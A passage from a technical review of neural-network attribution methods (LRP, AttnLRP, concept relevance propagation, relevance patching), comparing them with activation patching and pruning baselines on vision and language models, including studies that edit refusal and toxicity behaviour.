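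The units in this comparison are the entries of the vector that feeds the final classification layer. In a transformer, these entries are part of the residual stream's final vector, so their low clarity is unsurprising. They can also be negative, so the researchers counted each entry as two units, one for its highest values and one for its lowest. The result is weak evidence about MLP neurons, which come directly after a nonlinearity.

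The researchers also cropped images differently for vision transformers. They considered CRP unavailable for these models, although AttnLRP's rules had appeared a year earlier, so they instead enlarged the map of a unit's activation over the patch tokens. Such a map shows where the unit is active but not always what it responded to, because attention may have carried information into a patch from elsewhere in the image. Less accurate crops could account for part of the transformers' lower clarity.

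### How far to trust the labels

In user studies with more than 218 participants, the measures of clarity, similarity and multiple meanings all agreed well with people's ratings, with correlations above 0.74. These studies used neurons from ResNets.

To test the labels, the researchers used an image generator to make pictures of each candidate label and measured how strongly the labelled neuron responded. A score of 1 means the neuron responded more strongly to its own label than to any other on the list, and 0 means it responded least to its own label. With ImageNet's class names as labels, SemanticLens scored 0.75 on a ResNet, between two older labelling methods at 0.71 and 0.80. On VGG-13 it scored 0.58, and both older methods scored 0.68. Random labels scored 0.06 on the ResNet and 0.20 on VGG-13.

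The labels also depend on the multimodal model that assigns them. For the same neurons, the average score over five convolutional networks and three lists of labels was 0.54 with a version of CLIP designed for mobile phones, 0.52 with OpenAI's original and 0.49 with a version trained on the public LAION dataset. A model that encodes little about skin lesions would probably do much worse at labelling a medical network, so the researchers used a specialised one there.

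Even a correct label describes only what activates a neuron. In a VGG-16 trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, SemanticLens found neurons for rulers, plasters and reddened skin, and relevance scores showed that the network relied on them. After the researchers removed 40 of the layer's 512 neurons, adding a red tint to the images still lowered accuracy on harmless lesions and other skin diseases by more than 20 points. Retraining the network on images with artificial rulers, plasters and tints helped far more. Either the labels missed some neurons that carried information about redness, or the network could use redness without a neuron that looked like a redness detector.

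### Attributing CLIP's features

Dreyer and colleagues later studied vision transformers directly in their work on CLIP. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and scores how well an image and a text match by the cosine similarity between their output vectors. The study used sparse autoencoder features learned from the class token's vector after the last block, rather than single entries of that vector.

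Their attribution estimates how much the match score y would fall if feature j were switched off:

Rⱼ = y − y(with aⱼ = 0) ≈ aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ

If a feature has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.01, switching it off should lower a match of 0.25 to about 0.23. The gradient makes it possible to estimate this effect for all features at once, without switching any off.

The method comes from attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation of activation patching, and uses none of LRP's special rules. It would not have needed most of them, because only a normalisation step, a linear layer and the cosine similarity separate the features from the match score, with no attention or MLP blocks. The results therefore support the idea of dividing a prediction among hidden concepts, but they are not evidence for AttnLRP's treatment of attention.

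Cosine similarity does not depend on the length of the image vector, so the scores of all the features, the autoencoder's constant and its error term add up to almost zero, as gradient × input scores do in layer normalisation. The scores therefore also cannot be read as shares of the output. For example, a score of 0.02 estimates the effect of one feature, but it is not 8% of a match of 0.25.

### Testing the feature scores

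Dreyer and colleagues tested the scores on 100 ImageNet classes with 50 images each, switching off up to ten features per image. Activation × gradient ranked features better than the logit lens. Multiplying the logit lens's projection by the feature's activation removed most of the difference, so the logit lens did worse mainly because it doesn't account for how active a feature is in the image.

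In the reverse test, they started with all features off and restored the most important first. The gradient had a clearer advantage here, probably because it corrects for the overlap between a feature and the rest of the image vector. Integrated gradients did better than the simple gradient once many features were off, but took ten gradient calculations per image instead of one.

Activation alone was a poor guide to how much a feature contributed to the match. In the two largest models, the most active feature sometimes contributed nothing or even worked against the match. This supports the main argument for using relevance rather than activation, at least in the last layer of CLIP.

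Average scores worked less well. When the researchers ranked features by their average score on 500 random images and applied the ranking to a particular class, the logit lens beat all the other methods. A feature's importance for pictures of dogs is evidently a poor predictor of its importance for pictures of cranes, so users should average only over images of the kind they want to explain.

The features varied greatly in quality. In the second-largest model, ViT-L/14, 17,455 of the 30,000 features were active often enough to analyse. Most of them had low clarity, but those that fired more strongly on their reference images tended to be clearer (correlation 0.75). Together, the features received 5,363 different labels, compared with fewer than 500 for directions from principal component analysis. That comparison favours the autoencoder, because principal component analysis can find at most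 one direction per dimension, and the vector has only about a thousand dimensions.

### Searching for unexpected meanings

Dreyer and colleagues use two automatic searches for features that a user would not think to look for. One finds important features that match none of the expected labels. The expected labels were the roughly 21,000 class names of the full ImageNet database, and the search found features for clip art, video game graphics, maps of US states, watermarks, car logos and the letter O. It used strong activation as a substitute for relevance, so the results show that CLIP represents these things, but not that any particular prediction depends on them.

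The other search looks for features that are more relevant than usual. For each class, the researchers computed the mean and standard deviation of every feature's relevance over about 200 images of that class. They then took images from other classes that matched the class name suspiciously well, and calculated how unusual each feature's relevance was:

z = (relevance in this image − mean) / standard deviation

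They flagged features with a z-score above 3. Suppose a feature has a relevance of 0.01 in one of the 200 class images and zero in the rest. Its mean is 0.00005 and its standard deviation about 0.0007, so a relevance of 0.01 in a new image gives a z-score of 14. Features that are usually off therefore exceed the threshold very easily, and most of the flagged features rarely play a part in the class. This suits the purpose, but many of them could be harmless, so a person has to inspect them.

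Inspecting flagged features in the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP revealed four groups of errors. Some came from ambiguous words, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and others from compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", where a picture may fit only part of the name. CLIP also responded to writing in images and to objects that often appear alongside a class in the dataset.

The researchers then tried to repair the errors by changing the text. They replaced the short class name with ImageNet's full name, which adds synonyms ("goldfish, Carassius auratus"), or put the name into templates such as "an image of a goldfish". They measured how well the match score separated true images of the class from the misleading ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows the average change across the versions of CLIP they tested:

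| Cause of the error | Cases | Full name | Templates | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | 76 | +0.135 | +0.020 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns | 78 | +0.060 | −0.001 | +0.055 |
| Writing in the image | 21 | +0.068 | +0.063 | +0.117 |
| Dataset artefacts | 57 | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.005 |

The results fit the diagnosis, since a more precise name helped most with ambiguous words and did not help with dataset artefacts, which are unrelated to wording. For text in the image, the gain is clear only when both changes are combined, because the standard error for each change alone is more than half the gain. The researchers suspect that a longer prompt reduces the influence of short text in the image.

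Simple classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors, without any text, handled ambiguous words and writing better but relied more on dataset artefacts. Larger versions of CLIP did better overall, though none avoided the errors entirely.

These tests confirm that the model makes this type of error, but they don't show that the flagged feature causes it. A picture of a construction crane could match "crane" through many features at once. To test the feature's role, a researcher would switch it off and check whether the wrong match disappeared.

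Another weakness is that the study matched features to words with a small version of CLIP, which may share the ambiguities of the models under study. If it also connects both meanings of "crane", it could match a feature for building machinery to the name of the bird, and the search for unexpected meanings could miss that feature. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous language and misleading correlations can affect their labels.

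### A colour shortcut in melanoma detection

Dreyer and colleagues also applied their method to a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. They trained a simple classifier on its image vectors to separate melanoma from other lesions. Two of the most influential features responded to red and pink backgrounds, and both counted as evidence against melanoma.

If the classifier relied on redness in this way, making images redder should cause it to miss more melanomas. When the researchers doubled the red value of every pixel, up to the maximum, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%. Accuracy on the other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%, as expected of a classifier that now called more images harmless.

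They then computed a direction for redness by subtracting the average vector of images in which the main red feature was weak from the average vector of images in which it was strong. They retrained the classifier while adding random amounts of this direction to the image vectors. After retraining, the same tint lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6.

The attribution led the researchers to a weakness they could confirm and largely repair, which makes this the strongest of the transformer results here. But the tint reddened the lesion as well as the skin around it, and a doctor might legitimately use the colour of a lesion. The tint also affected every feature sensitive to red, so the experiment cannot show how much of the damage came through the two features the method had found.

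After the retraining, the main red feature counted as evidence for melanoma instead of against it. The classifier used the feature differently, but the feature and its label had not changed. Dreyer and colleagues consider the new role medically valid if the feature responds to redness in the lesion, but the label "red hue" does not specify where the redness is.

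## Comparisons with activation patching

Dreyer and colleagues used a gradient to estimate how CLIP's output would change if they switched off a feature. Activation patching measures such changes directly. A researcher runs the model on two similar prompts, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and records how the output changes.

A common test uses sentences such as "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In the second prompt the two names change places, so the right answer is "John". The metric L is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", and the effect of a component n is

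c(n) = L(first prompt, with n's activation from the second) − L(first prompt)

averaged over many pairs. If L is normally 4 and drops to 1 when the researcher patches an attention block, the effect is −3, so the block carries information about who gave the drink to whom.

Patching is used to evaluate attributions to hidden components because it changes the components directly, which deleting words cannot do. The inserted activation also comes from an ordinary sentence, so it is less likely than a zero to put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. However, patching only detects differences between the two prompts. A neuron that makes the model predict a name, regardless of which name, has the same activation in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, even though the prediction may depend on it heavily.

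Patching also takes a lot of compute, because every component needs its own forward pass. The five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, with two to four billion parameters, have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Patching the connections between components takes many passes even in a small model. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), GPT-2 Small has about 10,000 connections between its heads, MLP blocks and residual stream.

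### From attribution patching to relevance patching

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components at once, using a forward pass for each prompt and a single backward pass:

c(n) ≈ (n_patch − n_original) · ∂L/∂n

The gradient comes from the original run and describes small changes, but a patch can be a large change. If the output is flat around the original activation, the estimated effect of the patch is close to zero even if the component matters a lot. Integrated gradients reduce this problem but need several backward passes.

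Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the single backward pass but replace the gradient with LRP's propagation coefficient ρ:

c(n) ≈ (n_patch − n_original) · ρ(n)

The coefficient ρ is a unit's relevance divided by its activation, which equals the modified gradient described earlier. Relevance patching (RelP) therefore differs from ordinary relevance only in multiplying ρ by the change in activation instead of the activation.

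A small example shows when this helps. Suppose a normalisation step divides a vector by its length, and the output is the first entry of the normalised vector. The original vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the output is 0.6. A patch changes the vector to (−3, 4), which gives −0.6, so the true effect is −1.2. The gradient with respect to the first entry is 0.128, because increasing that entry also makes the vector longer, so attribution patching predicts −6 · 0.128 = −0.77. LRP treats the divisor as a constant and predicts −6 / 5 = −1.2, the true effect.

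LRP gets this right because the patch changed the vector's direction but not its length. If the patch had doubled the vector to (6, 8), the output would have stayed at 0.6. The gradient would have correctly predicted no change, while LRP would have predicted an increase of 0.6. Swapping two names probably changes directions more than lengths, which suits RelP.

### The test on indirect objects

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built 100 pairs of such sentences and ran all three methods on eight models. The table shows how well the two estimates correlated with true patching, with attribution patching first and RelP second in each cell:

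| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 / 0.993 | 0.961 / 0.982 | 0.671 / 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 / 0.967 | 0.981 / 0.986 | 0.728 / 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
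| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 / 0.981 | 0.933 / 0.965 | 0.684 / 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The improvement was greatest for MLP outputs, where attribution patching failed in GPT-2 Large and RelP was almost perfect. For attention outputs, attribution patching already worked well in most models, so there was less room for improvement.

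Qwen2-7B, the largest model, is the exception. RelP still beat attribution patching there, but its estimates explain only 30% to 39% of the variation in the true effects. The model family is probably not the cause, because RelP's estimates had correlations above 0.9 with the true effects in the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B. One large model is too few to tell whether RelP gets worse with size, but most models in use today are at least as large as this one.

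The test is also less informative about neurons than the MLP column suggests, because the researchers summed the scores over all entries of a block's output. A method could divide relevance wrongly among the neurons inside a block and still get the total right. Correlation also ignores scale, and a few components with very large effects can dominate it. In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching was notably unreliable at the first MLP block, and fixing that block might account for much of the improvement.

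### What the comparison implies about attention

The RelP paper lists CP-LRP's attention rule among its rules for transformers, but the experiments did not apply it. The backward pass used the ordinary gradient through the attention weights. This matches how AttnLRP treats the softmax, but it leaves out AttnLRP's equal split of relevance at the products around the softmax. The results therefore support the rules that CP-LRP and AttnLRP share, such as the constant divisor in normalisation, but cannot show which of the two handles attention better. Later studies use the name RelP for a version that does hold attention weights constant, so results reported under that name do not always come from the same method.

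*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh et al., 2026) tests AttnLRP's attention rules more directly. The method starts with the direction in the residual stream that raises the target token's score and carries it backward through the model. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the direction at that point. The method takes its softmax rule from AttnLRP. By default, it gives the values half the weight in an attention head and the queries and keys a quarter each, and splits the weight equally between the two branches of a gated MLP block. AttnLRP's rules produce the same proportions, so the two methods should give nearly identical scores in a model such as Llama.

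Jantsch and colleagues compared their scores with exact patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, using 200 indirect-object prompts. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. Among heads with a real causal effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and every score had the right sign. Over all heads it was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. This is a good result for a method that uses only one prompt of each pair, but the comparison covers a single task and no neurons.

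They also varied the weights, using a set of factual statements. Giving no weight to queries, keys and gates corresponds to CP-LRP. For ranking input tokens, putting 50% to 70% of the weight on the values and the ungated MLP branch worked best. For ranking heads and neurons, the best share was only about 20%, and results fell sharply above that. This supports the earlier argument that CP-LRP leaves out too much for finding important hidden units. They varied attention and gates both together and separately, but measured success by setting components to zero rather than by patching.

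In a broader version of that zeroing test, the method scored 123.5 on the factual statements, against 81.4 for attribution patching. On the indirect-object task, the method scored 86.9 and attribution patching 84.4, but ranking attention heads by the size of their activations scored higher than both, at 92.9. The main comparisons did not include RelP.

The method is much faster than patching on long texts. On SQuAD v2 with Llama 3.1 8B, it took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 for patching. The results also confirm that the softmax constants matter for conservation. On a measure where 0 means the input scores sum to the target score, the method got 0.73 and gradient × input got 1.01.

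### Feature circuits and neuron circuits

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits, which are small sets of components that carry out a task. Their task was subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model has to prefer "have" to "has". To test a circuit, they fixed every component outside it at its average activation and calculated

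faithfulness = (L(circuit) − L(nothing)) / (L(full model) − L(nothing))

Here L(nothing) is the result when all components are fixed at their averages. If the full model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, the circuit alone 3 points above and the fully averaged model 0, the faithfulness is 0.75.

About 100 sparse autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and somewhat more faithful for neurons. The features were not sufficient on their own, since removing the autoencoders' error terms from the residual stream severely damaged performance.

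This is a weaker argument against using neurons as concept units if "neuron" means an entry of an MLP block's output, because those entries are in the residual stream's coordinates, which have no special meaning. Arora and colleagues, who developed RelP independently at about the same time, point out that earlier circuit studies had used neurons in this sense. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues followed one of those studies, so their 1,500 neurons are probably of this kind.

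In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that circuits of true MLP neurons, taken after the nonlinearity, were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries. When they ranked units by integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits. Ranking by RelP closed the gap and produced the circuit of about 200 neurons described earlier. The models differ, and Arora and colleagues suggest that the gated MLP blocks in newer models may favour small neuron circuits. Even so, the figure of 1,500 is weak evidence against MLP neurons.

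Two of their other tests bear directly on concept relevance propagation. When they had no second prompt, they scored each neuron by its activation times ρ, which is its ordinary relevance. This method again found smaller and more faithful circuits than integrated gradients did.

They also ranked the connections between neurons by how much of a later neuron's relevance passes back to an earlier one. CRP computes the same quantity when it masks every neuron except the later one. In a starting set of 1,000 neurons, the top 10% of connections preserved over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb, and integrated gradients did worse. The best version blocked paths through the MLP layers in between, so the result supports conditional relevance more for direct connections than for long chains.

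Sparse autoencoder features do not clearly solve the remaining problems with neurons either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured how often the same neurons recur across examples of one task. With RelP, a median of only 4.5% of the neurons in an example's circuit also appeared in at least half of the other examples' circuits. The study tested features only in Gemma 2 2B, where feature circuits were only slightly more consistent than neuron circuits and about as specific to their task.

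### Where RelP does worse

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also found that RelP and integrated gradients often disagree. Across six tasks and five models, the rank correlation between their scores for heads and MLP blocks was only 0.36. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, which is less than the 0.56 overlap between integrated-gradient circuits for two different tasks. The two methods therefore cannot both be close to true patching on these tasks, but the study did not run patching to find out which was closer.

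Switching off the circuits found by RelP did much less damage than switching off those found by integrated gradients. The loss of accuracy beyond that from removing a random set of the same size averaged 11% of the original accuracy for RelP and 56% for integrated gradients.

Part of this difference comes from which components each method selects. In the Gemma models, over 90% of the components chosen by integrated gradients were whole MLP blocks, which every task needs. Switching off another task's circuit did almost as much harm as switching off the task's own circuit. The large effect is therefore weak evidence that integrated gradients found the mechanism for a particular task, but it does show that RelP can miss components the model depends on heavily.

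Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, compared LRP coefficients with ordinary gradients in cross-layer transcoders. A cross-layer transcoder is an auxiliary network that stands in for a model's MLP blocks. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to several later ones. The researchers kept a limited number of features per prompt and measured faithfulness on the indirect-object task:

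| Features kept | Llama 3.2 1B, RelP | Llama 3.2 1B, gradient | Gemma 2 2B, RelP | Gemma 2 2B, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

RelP was clearly behind on Llama with few features and slightly behind on Gemma. The methods practically tied on a second measure, KL divergence, which compares the model's full output distribution before and after pruning. With 50 features on Llama, RelP scored 1.32 and the gradient 1.33, where lower is better. With 400 or more features, the methods converged. Chen and colleagues adapted RelP to transcoders themselves and were promoting their own gradient method. Still, RelP's large advantage for MLP outputs did not carry over to these features. This may be because a transcoder replaces the MLP blocks, leaving fewer nonlinear steps for LRP's rules to correct.

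The same study also shows a weakness in patching. Chen and colleagues tried selecting features by intervening on them one at a time. With 50 features on Llama, this gave a divergence of 1.26, slightly better than the gradient method. But with 200 features it had improved only to 1.22, while the gradient method had reached 0.85. Most single interventions had no effect because other features compensated for the change. On average, only about 255 features per prompt in Llama and 185 in Gemma had any measurable effect, so patching could not rank the rest. Leave-one-out tests on words have the same problem with input words that patching has here with hidden units.

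To account for such interactions, Chen and colleagues measured how much two features do together beyond the sum of what each does alone:

synergy(f, g) = M(f and g) − M(f) − M(g)

M is how much of the model's original behaviour the features restore. In Llama, a feature for tokens beginning with "J" had a synergy of about +0.16 with a feature for given names, so the pair raised M by more than the sum of their separate effects. The "J" feature's synergy with a feature for the name "Jacob" was about −0.38, probably because the two carry overlapping information. Using positive synergies to choose between features near the cut-off lowered the divergence with 50 features from 1.33 to 1.22 and raised faithfulness from 0.27 to 0.30.

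## Tests that switch off the neurons ranked most or least relevant

Deletion tests, which remove words or pixels from an input, also work on the neurons inside a model. Researchers switch off the lowest-ranked neurons in one run and the highest-ranked in another, then compare how much the model's performance drops.

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared seven rankings on five language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters by setting rows of weight matrices to zero. Each row holds the weights that produce one number in a layer's output, so zeroing the row fixes that number at zero. In a gated MLP block, zeroing a row in either of the two matrices that expand the token's vector switches off one MLP neuron. The other rows produce single entries of queries, keys, values or block outputs, which are less natural concept units. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, about two-thirds of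 the 1.38 million rows are in the expanding matrices.

Two of the rankings came from attribution methods, AttnLRP and integrated gradients with 16 steps, and a third, the consensus, averaged their ranks. One of the other four was random, and the rest used the average size of a row's weights, the average size of its output (mean activation), and a version of Wanda, a pruning method that multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input. All the rankings that needed text used the same 128 short Wikipedia samples.

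### Perplexity after removal

The main measure of damage was perplexity, which describes how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token))

Here p is the probability the model gave to each of the N tokens that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 10.6 before any removal. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would score about 128,000. A perplexity above that means the model confidently predicts the wrong tokens.

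| Ranking | Lowest 5% removed | Lowest 30% removed | Highest 5% removed | Highest 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,647 | 762,286 | 101 | 645,432 |
| Weight size | 91,800 | 1.05 million | 21,800 | 2.03 million |
| Wanda, adapted to rows | 77,800 | 360,083 | 38,100 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 4,175 | 139,874 | 715,000 | 930,749 |
| AttnLRP | 71 | 830 | 611,000 | 8.32 million |
| Integrated gradients | 13 | 98 | 653,000 | 1.40 million |
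| Consensus | 13 | 66 | 3.26 million | 1.54 million |

The attribution methods were far better than mean activation at finding rows the model didn't need, because many rows with low average output were essential. Mean activation found important rows about as well as the attribution methods did, since removing its top-ranked 5% destroyed the model.

At 30% removal, AttnLRP's ranking gave the highest perplexity, 8.32 million. This is of little use for comparing the rankings, because by then every ranking, including the random one, had made the model worse than uniform guessing. Chance also has a large effect on the results. Removing the "lowest" and "highest" 5% of a random list should do the same damage on average, yet the two perplexities differ by a factor of more than 50.

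Task accuracy also makes the perplexity of 830 less impressive than its contrast with 762,286 suggests. Eswar and colleagues tested the pruned models on eight standard tasks, such as science questions and sentence completion. The intact LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 67.1%. Removing 10% of rows lowered the average to 58.4% when the rows were those ranked lowest by integrated gradients, 32.5% when they were those ranked lowest by AttnLRP, and 31.3% when they were chosen at random. On these tasks, removing the rows AttnLRP ranked lowest was therefore hardly safer than removing random ones.

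AttnLRP did better on some of the other models. On Qwen3-8B, it kept 55.3% accuracy at 10% removal, close to the 58.9% for integrated gradients. At 30% removal, it gave lower perplexity than integrated gradients on the two smallest Llama models (288 against 603, and 599 against 993) but higher perplexity on the three larger models. Gemma-3-12B was an exception to the general pattern. Removing 10% of its rows using mean activation or Wanda left perplexity unchanged, while using AttnLRP raised it from 19 to 36.

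### Random rows from the same layers

A ranking can succeed by choosing the right layers even if its choice of rows within each layer is no better than chance. To check this, the researchers counted the rows each method removed from each layer, then removed the same number of randomly chosen rows from that layer.

| Lowest 30% removed | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP's rows | 830 | 724 |
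| Random rows, AttnLRP's layer counts | 459 | 649 |
| Integrated gradients' rows | 98 | 229 |
| Random rows, integrated gradients' layer counts | 1,301 | 3,239 |

AttnLRP did worse than its own control on both models. Its advantage over a purely random choice therefore came from how it spread the removals across the layers. Integrated gradients outperformed its control by a factor of more than ten, so it found dispensable rows within layers.

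Eswar and colleagues use these controls to show, correctly, that layer choice alone cannot explain the consensus ranking's success, but they don't discuss what the same results imply for AttnLRP. They don't report the spread of the controls, so AttnLRP's deficit could be partly due to chance. Even so, a ranking that worked well within layers should have beaten the controls easily.

This result counts against concept relevance propagation (CRP), which depends on comparing neurons within a layer, but the study does not test CRP directly. It averages importance over many texts and predictions, whereas CRP ranks neurons for a single prediction and relies more on the top of the ranking than the bottom.

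The small amount of text may have hurt AttnLRP, whose ranking changed most with the sample. Its scores from 8 texts had a rank correlation of 0.913 with its scores from 128, compared with 0.965 for integrated gradients, 0.994 for mean activation and 0.9998 for Wanda. But using 128 texts instead of 8 only lowered the model's perplexity from 1,092 to 830 when AttnLRP was used to choose which 30% of neurons to remove. The two most stable rankings were among the worst in the removal test, so stability alone doesn't show that a ranking is good.

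### Making a model refuse

In the second half of the study, the researchers looked for rows that affect whether a model refuses harmful requests. They used chat models and pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless. The score they explained was the model's preference for openings such as "I must decline" over openings such as "Sure". A row with negative relevance to this score pushes the model to comply.

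For each row, they averaged this push towards compliance over the harmful prompts and over the harmless ones, and converted both averages into ranks from 0 to 1 within the layer. They then calculated

score = rank(harmful) − rank(harmless) − λ · rank(ordinary text)

The last term protects rows that are important for general language, and λ sets how strongly. With λ = 0.5, a row with ranks of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.40 scores 0.45. A row that promotes compliance equally on both kinds of prompt, with ranks of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40, scores −0.20 and stays in the model.

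Zeroing the top-scoring rows made the model refuse more often. The unedited LLaMA-3.1-8B refused between 2% of harmful requests (on legal topics) and 49% (on hate). The next table gives the refusal rates after the edit. Its last column shows how far AttnLRP and integrated gradients agreed on the top 1% of rows, as the number of shared rows divided by the number that either method selected:

| Topic | AttnLRP's rows | Random rows, same layers | Integrated gradients' rows | Overlap |
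|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% | 84.4% | 5.9% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% | 83.8% | 5.7% |
| Adult content | 49.8% | 4.3% | 54.4% | 4.6% |
| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% | 57.6% | 4.7% |
| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% | 54.0% | 4.1% |

This time AttnLRP clearly did better than choosing random rows from the same layers, on every topic, so it can pick out particular rows within a layer when the target is a specific decision. Removing rows with high average activation had the opposite effect, cutting refusals on the hate topic from 49% to 12%.

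The rates are somewhat optimistic because, for each case, the researchers tried 36 combinations of λ and the number of rows and kept the one that produced the most refusals while staying within their limits on side effects. Integrated gradients did better than the other attribution method in nine of ten cases on the two small Llama models, but on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each method did better in five of the ten cases.

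The edits also did a lot of damage. After AttnLRP's hate and crime edits, the model still refused fewer than 1% of the matched harmless prompts. But on a harder set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, refusals rose from about 30% to 78% with the hate edit and 88% with the crime edit. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 51% to 29% and 19%, respectively. After the medical and legal edits, which zeroed 10% of all rows, the model solved none of these problems.

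Eswar and colleagues describe refusal as concentrated in the MLP blocks, because 77.6% of AttnLRP's top rows in LLaMA-3.1-8B came from the expanding matrices. Those matrices contain about 67% of all rows, so the concentration is mild.

### Many sets for one behaviour

At these overlaps, if each method selected 100 rows, the two lists would share between 6 and 11, compared with about one by chance. The two methods thus reached similar refusal rates by removing largely different parts of the model.

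A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's score for complying is 4 points higher than its score for refusing, and ten neurons each add 1 point to the score for complying. Switching off any five of them makes the model refuse. There are 252 such sets, and some pairs of them share no neurons. A researcher who found one set might call it the location of the behaviour, but another researcher would have equally good evidence for a different set.

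A successful removal therefore shows that removing the set is enough to change the behaviour, but not that the set is unique, or even that the behaviour depends on it more than on other sets. Eswar and colleagues make the same distinction and say that anyone who presents the top rows as the mechanism needs stronger evidence. In their experiment, the removed rows had pushed the model to comply, so the tendency to refuse that took over must be in the parts that remained.

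CRP's list of relevant neurons may correctly describe which neurons contributed most to a prediction in one forward pass, because relevance divides up what the model computed. But that does not mean the concept is stored only in those neurons.

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025), which searches for circuits down to single neurons, found that larger models generally tolerated as much pruning as smaller ones or more on the same tasks, so redundancy may grow with size. Rankings that score units one at a time can also miss units that work together. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) report that attribution patching discards some cooperating attention heads when it has to find a very small circuit. Their method preserves those heads by using attribution only to narrow down the candidates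 and then learning which connections to keep.

### Pruning and correcting a model with relevance

Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, used AttnLRP to remove single weights as well as whole neurons. A weight's relevance is the amount that LRP sends back along that connection, averaged over a set of texts. Removing half the weights in every row gave these perplexities:

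| Model | Intact | Weight size | Wanda | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 7.98 | 24.42 | 11.52 | 11.85 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.48 | 16.13 | 6.94 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.13 | 206.82 | 9.86 | 9.82 |

Wanda was slightly ahead of LRP on two of the three models and kept 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points more accuracy on all three, although it needs no backward pass. With 8,192 texts instead of 128, LRP's perplexity on TinyLlama fell to 11.35, below Wanda's 11.52.

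These results differ from Wanda's very poor performance in the audit because the two studies compared different things. The original Wanda ranks each weight only against others in the same row. Eswar and colleagues summed the scores in each row and ranked the rows across the whole model, so layers with larger activations can dominate the ranking. Their version is a weak baseline, so the audit exaggerates the advantage of attribution over simpler methods.

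LRP did better when Hatefi and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that carry out one task. They used OPT-125M, a small language model, and the indirect-object sentences described earlier. They removed weights from the model's MLP layers, starting with the least important, and tracked accuracy. LRP let them remove the most weights before accuracy fell, followed by Wanda, with the plain gradient and neuron activation clearly behind. This fits the difference between the methods, since LRP explains a particular output while Wanda uses only weights and activations.

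They then tried to remove unwanted behaviour from OPT. They collected 93 prompts to which the model gave extremely toxic answers, and 128 ordinary texts, and ranked each neuron by

R(difference) = R(ordinary text) − R(toxic answers)

A neuron with a relevance of 0.1 for ordinary text and 0.9 for toxic answers scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so it is among the first to be switched off. Switching off 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the first MLP layers, clearly lowered average toxicity without raising perplexity on ordinary text. In a similar experiment with 53 prompts that made the model repeat itself, removing about 7,000 weights (0.03%) made the answers less repetitive. LRP worked better than Wanda or the gradient in both experiments.

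The correction is promising, but the test is lenient. The researchers measured toxicity on prompts from the set they had used to choose the neurons. They had also selected those prompts for their extreme answers, so almost any change that altered the answers would tend to lower the average toxicity. Removing equally many neurons chosen by Wanda or the gradient had less effect, which partly addresses this objection. Testing on new prompts and comparing with randomly chosen neurons would address the rest. The change in toxicity also varied widely from prompt to prompt.

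### How small a unit can researchers measure?

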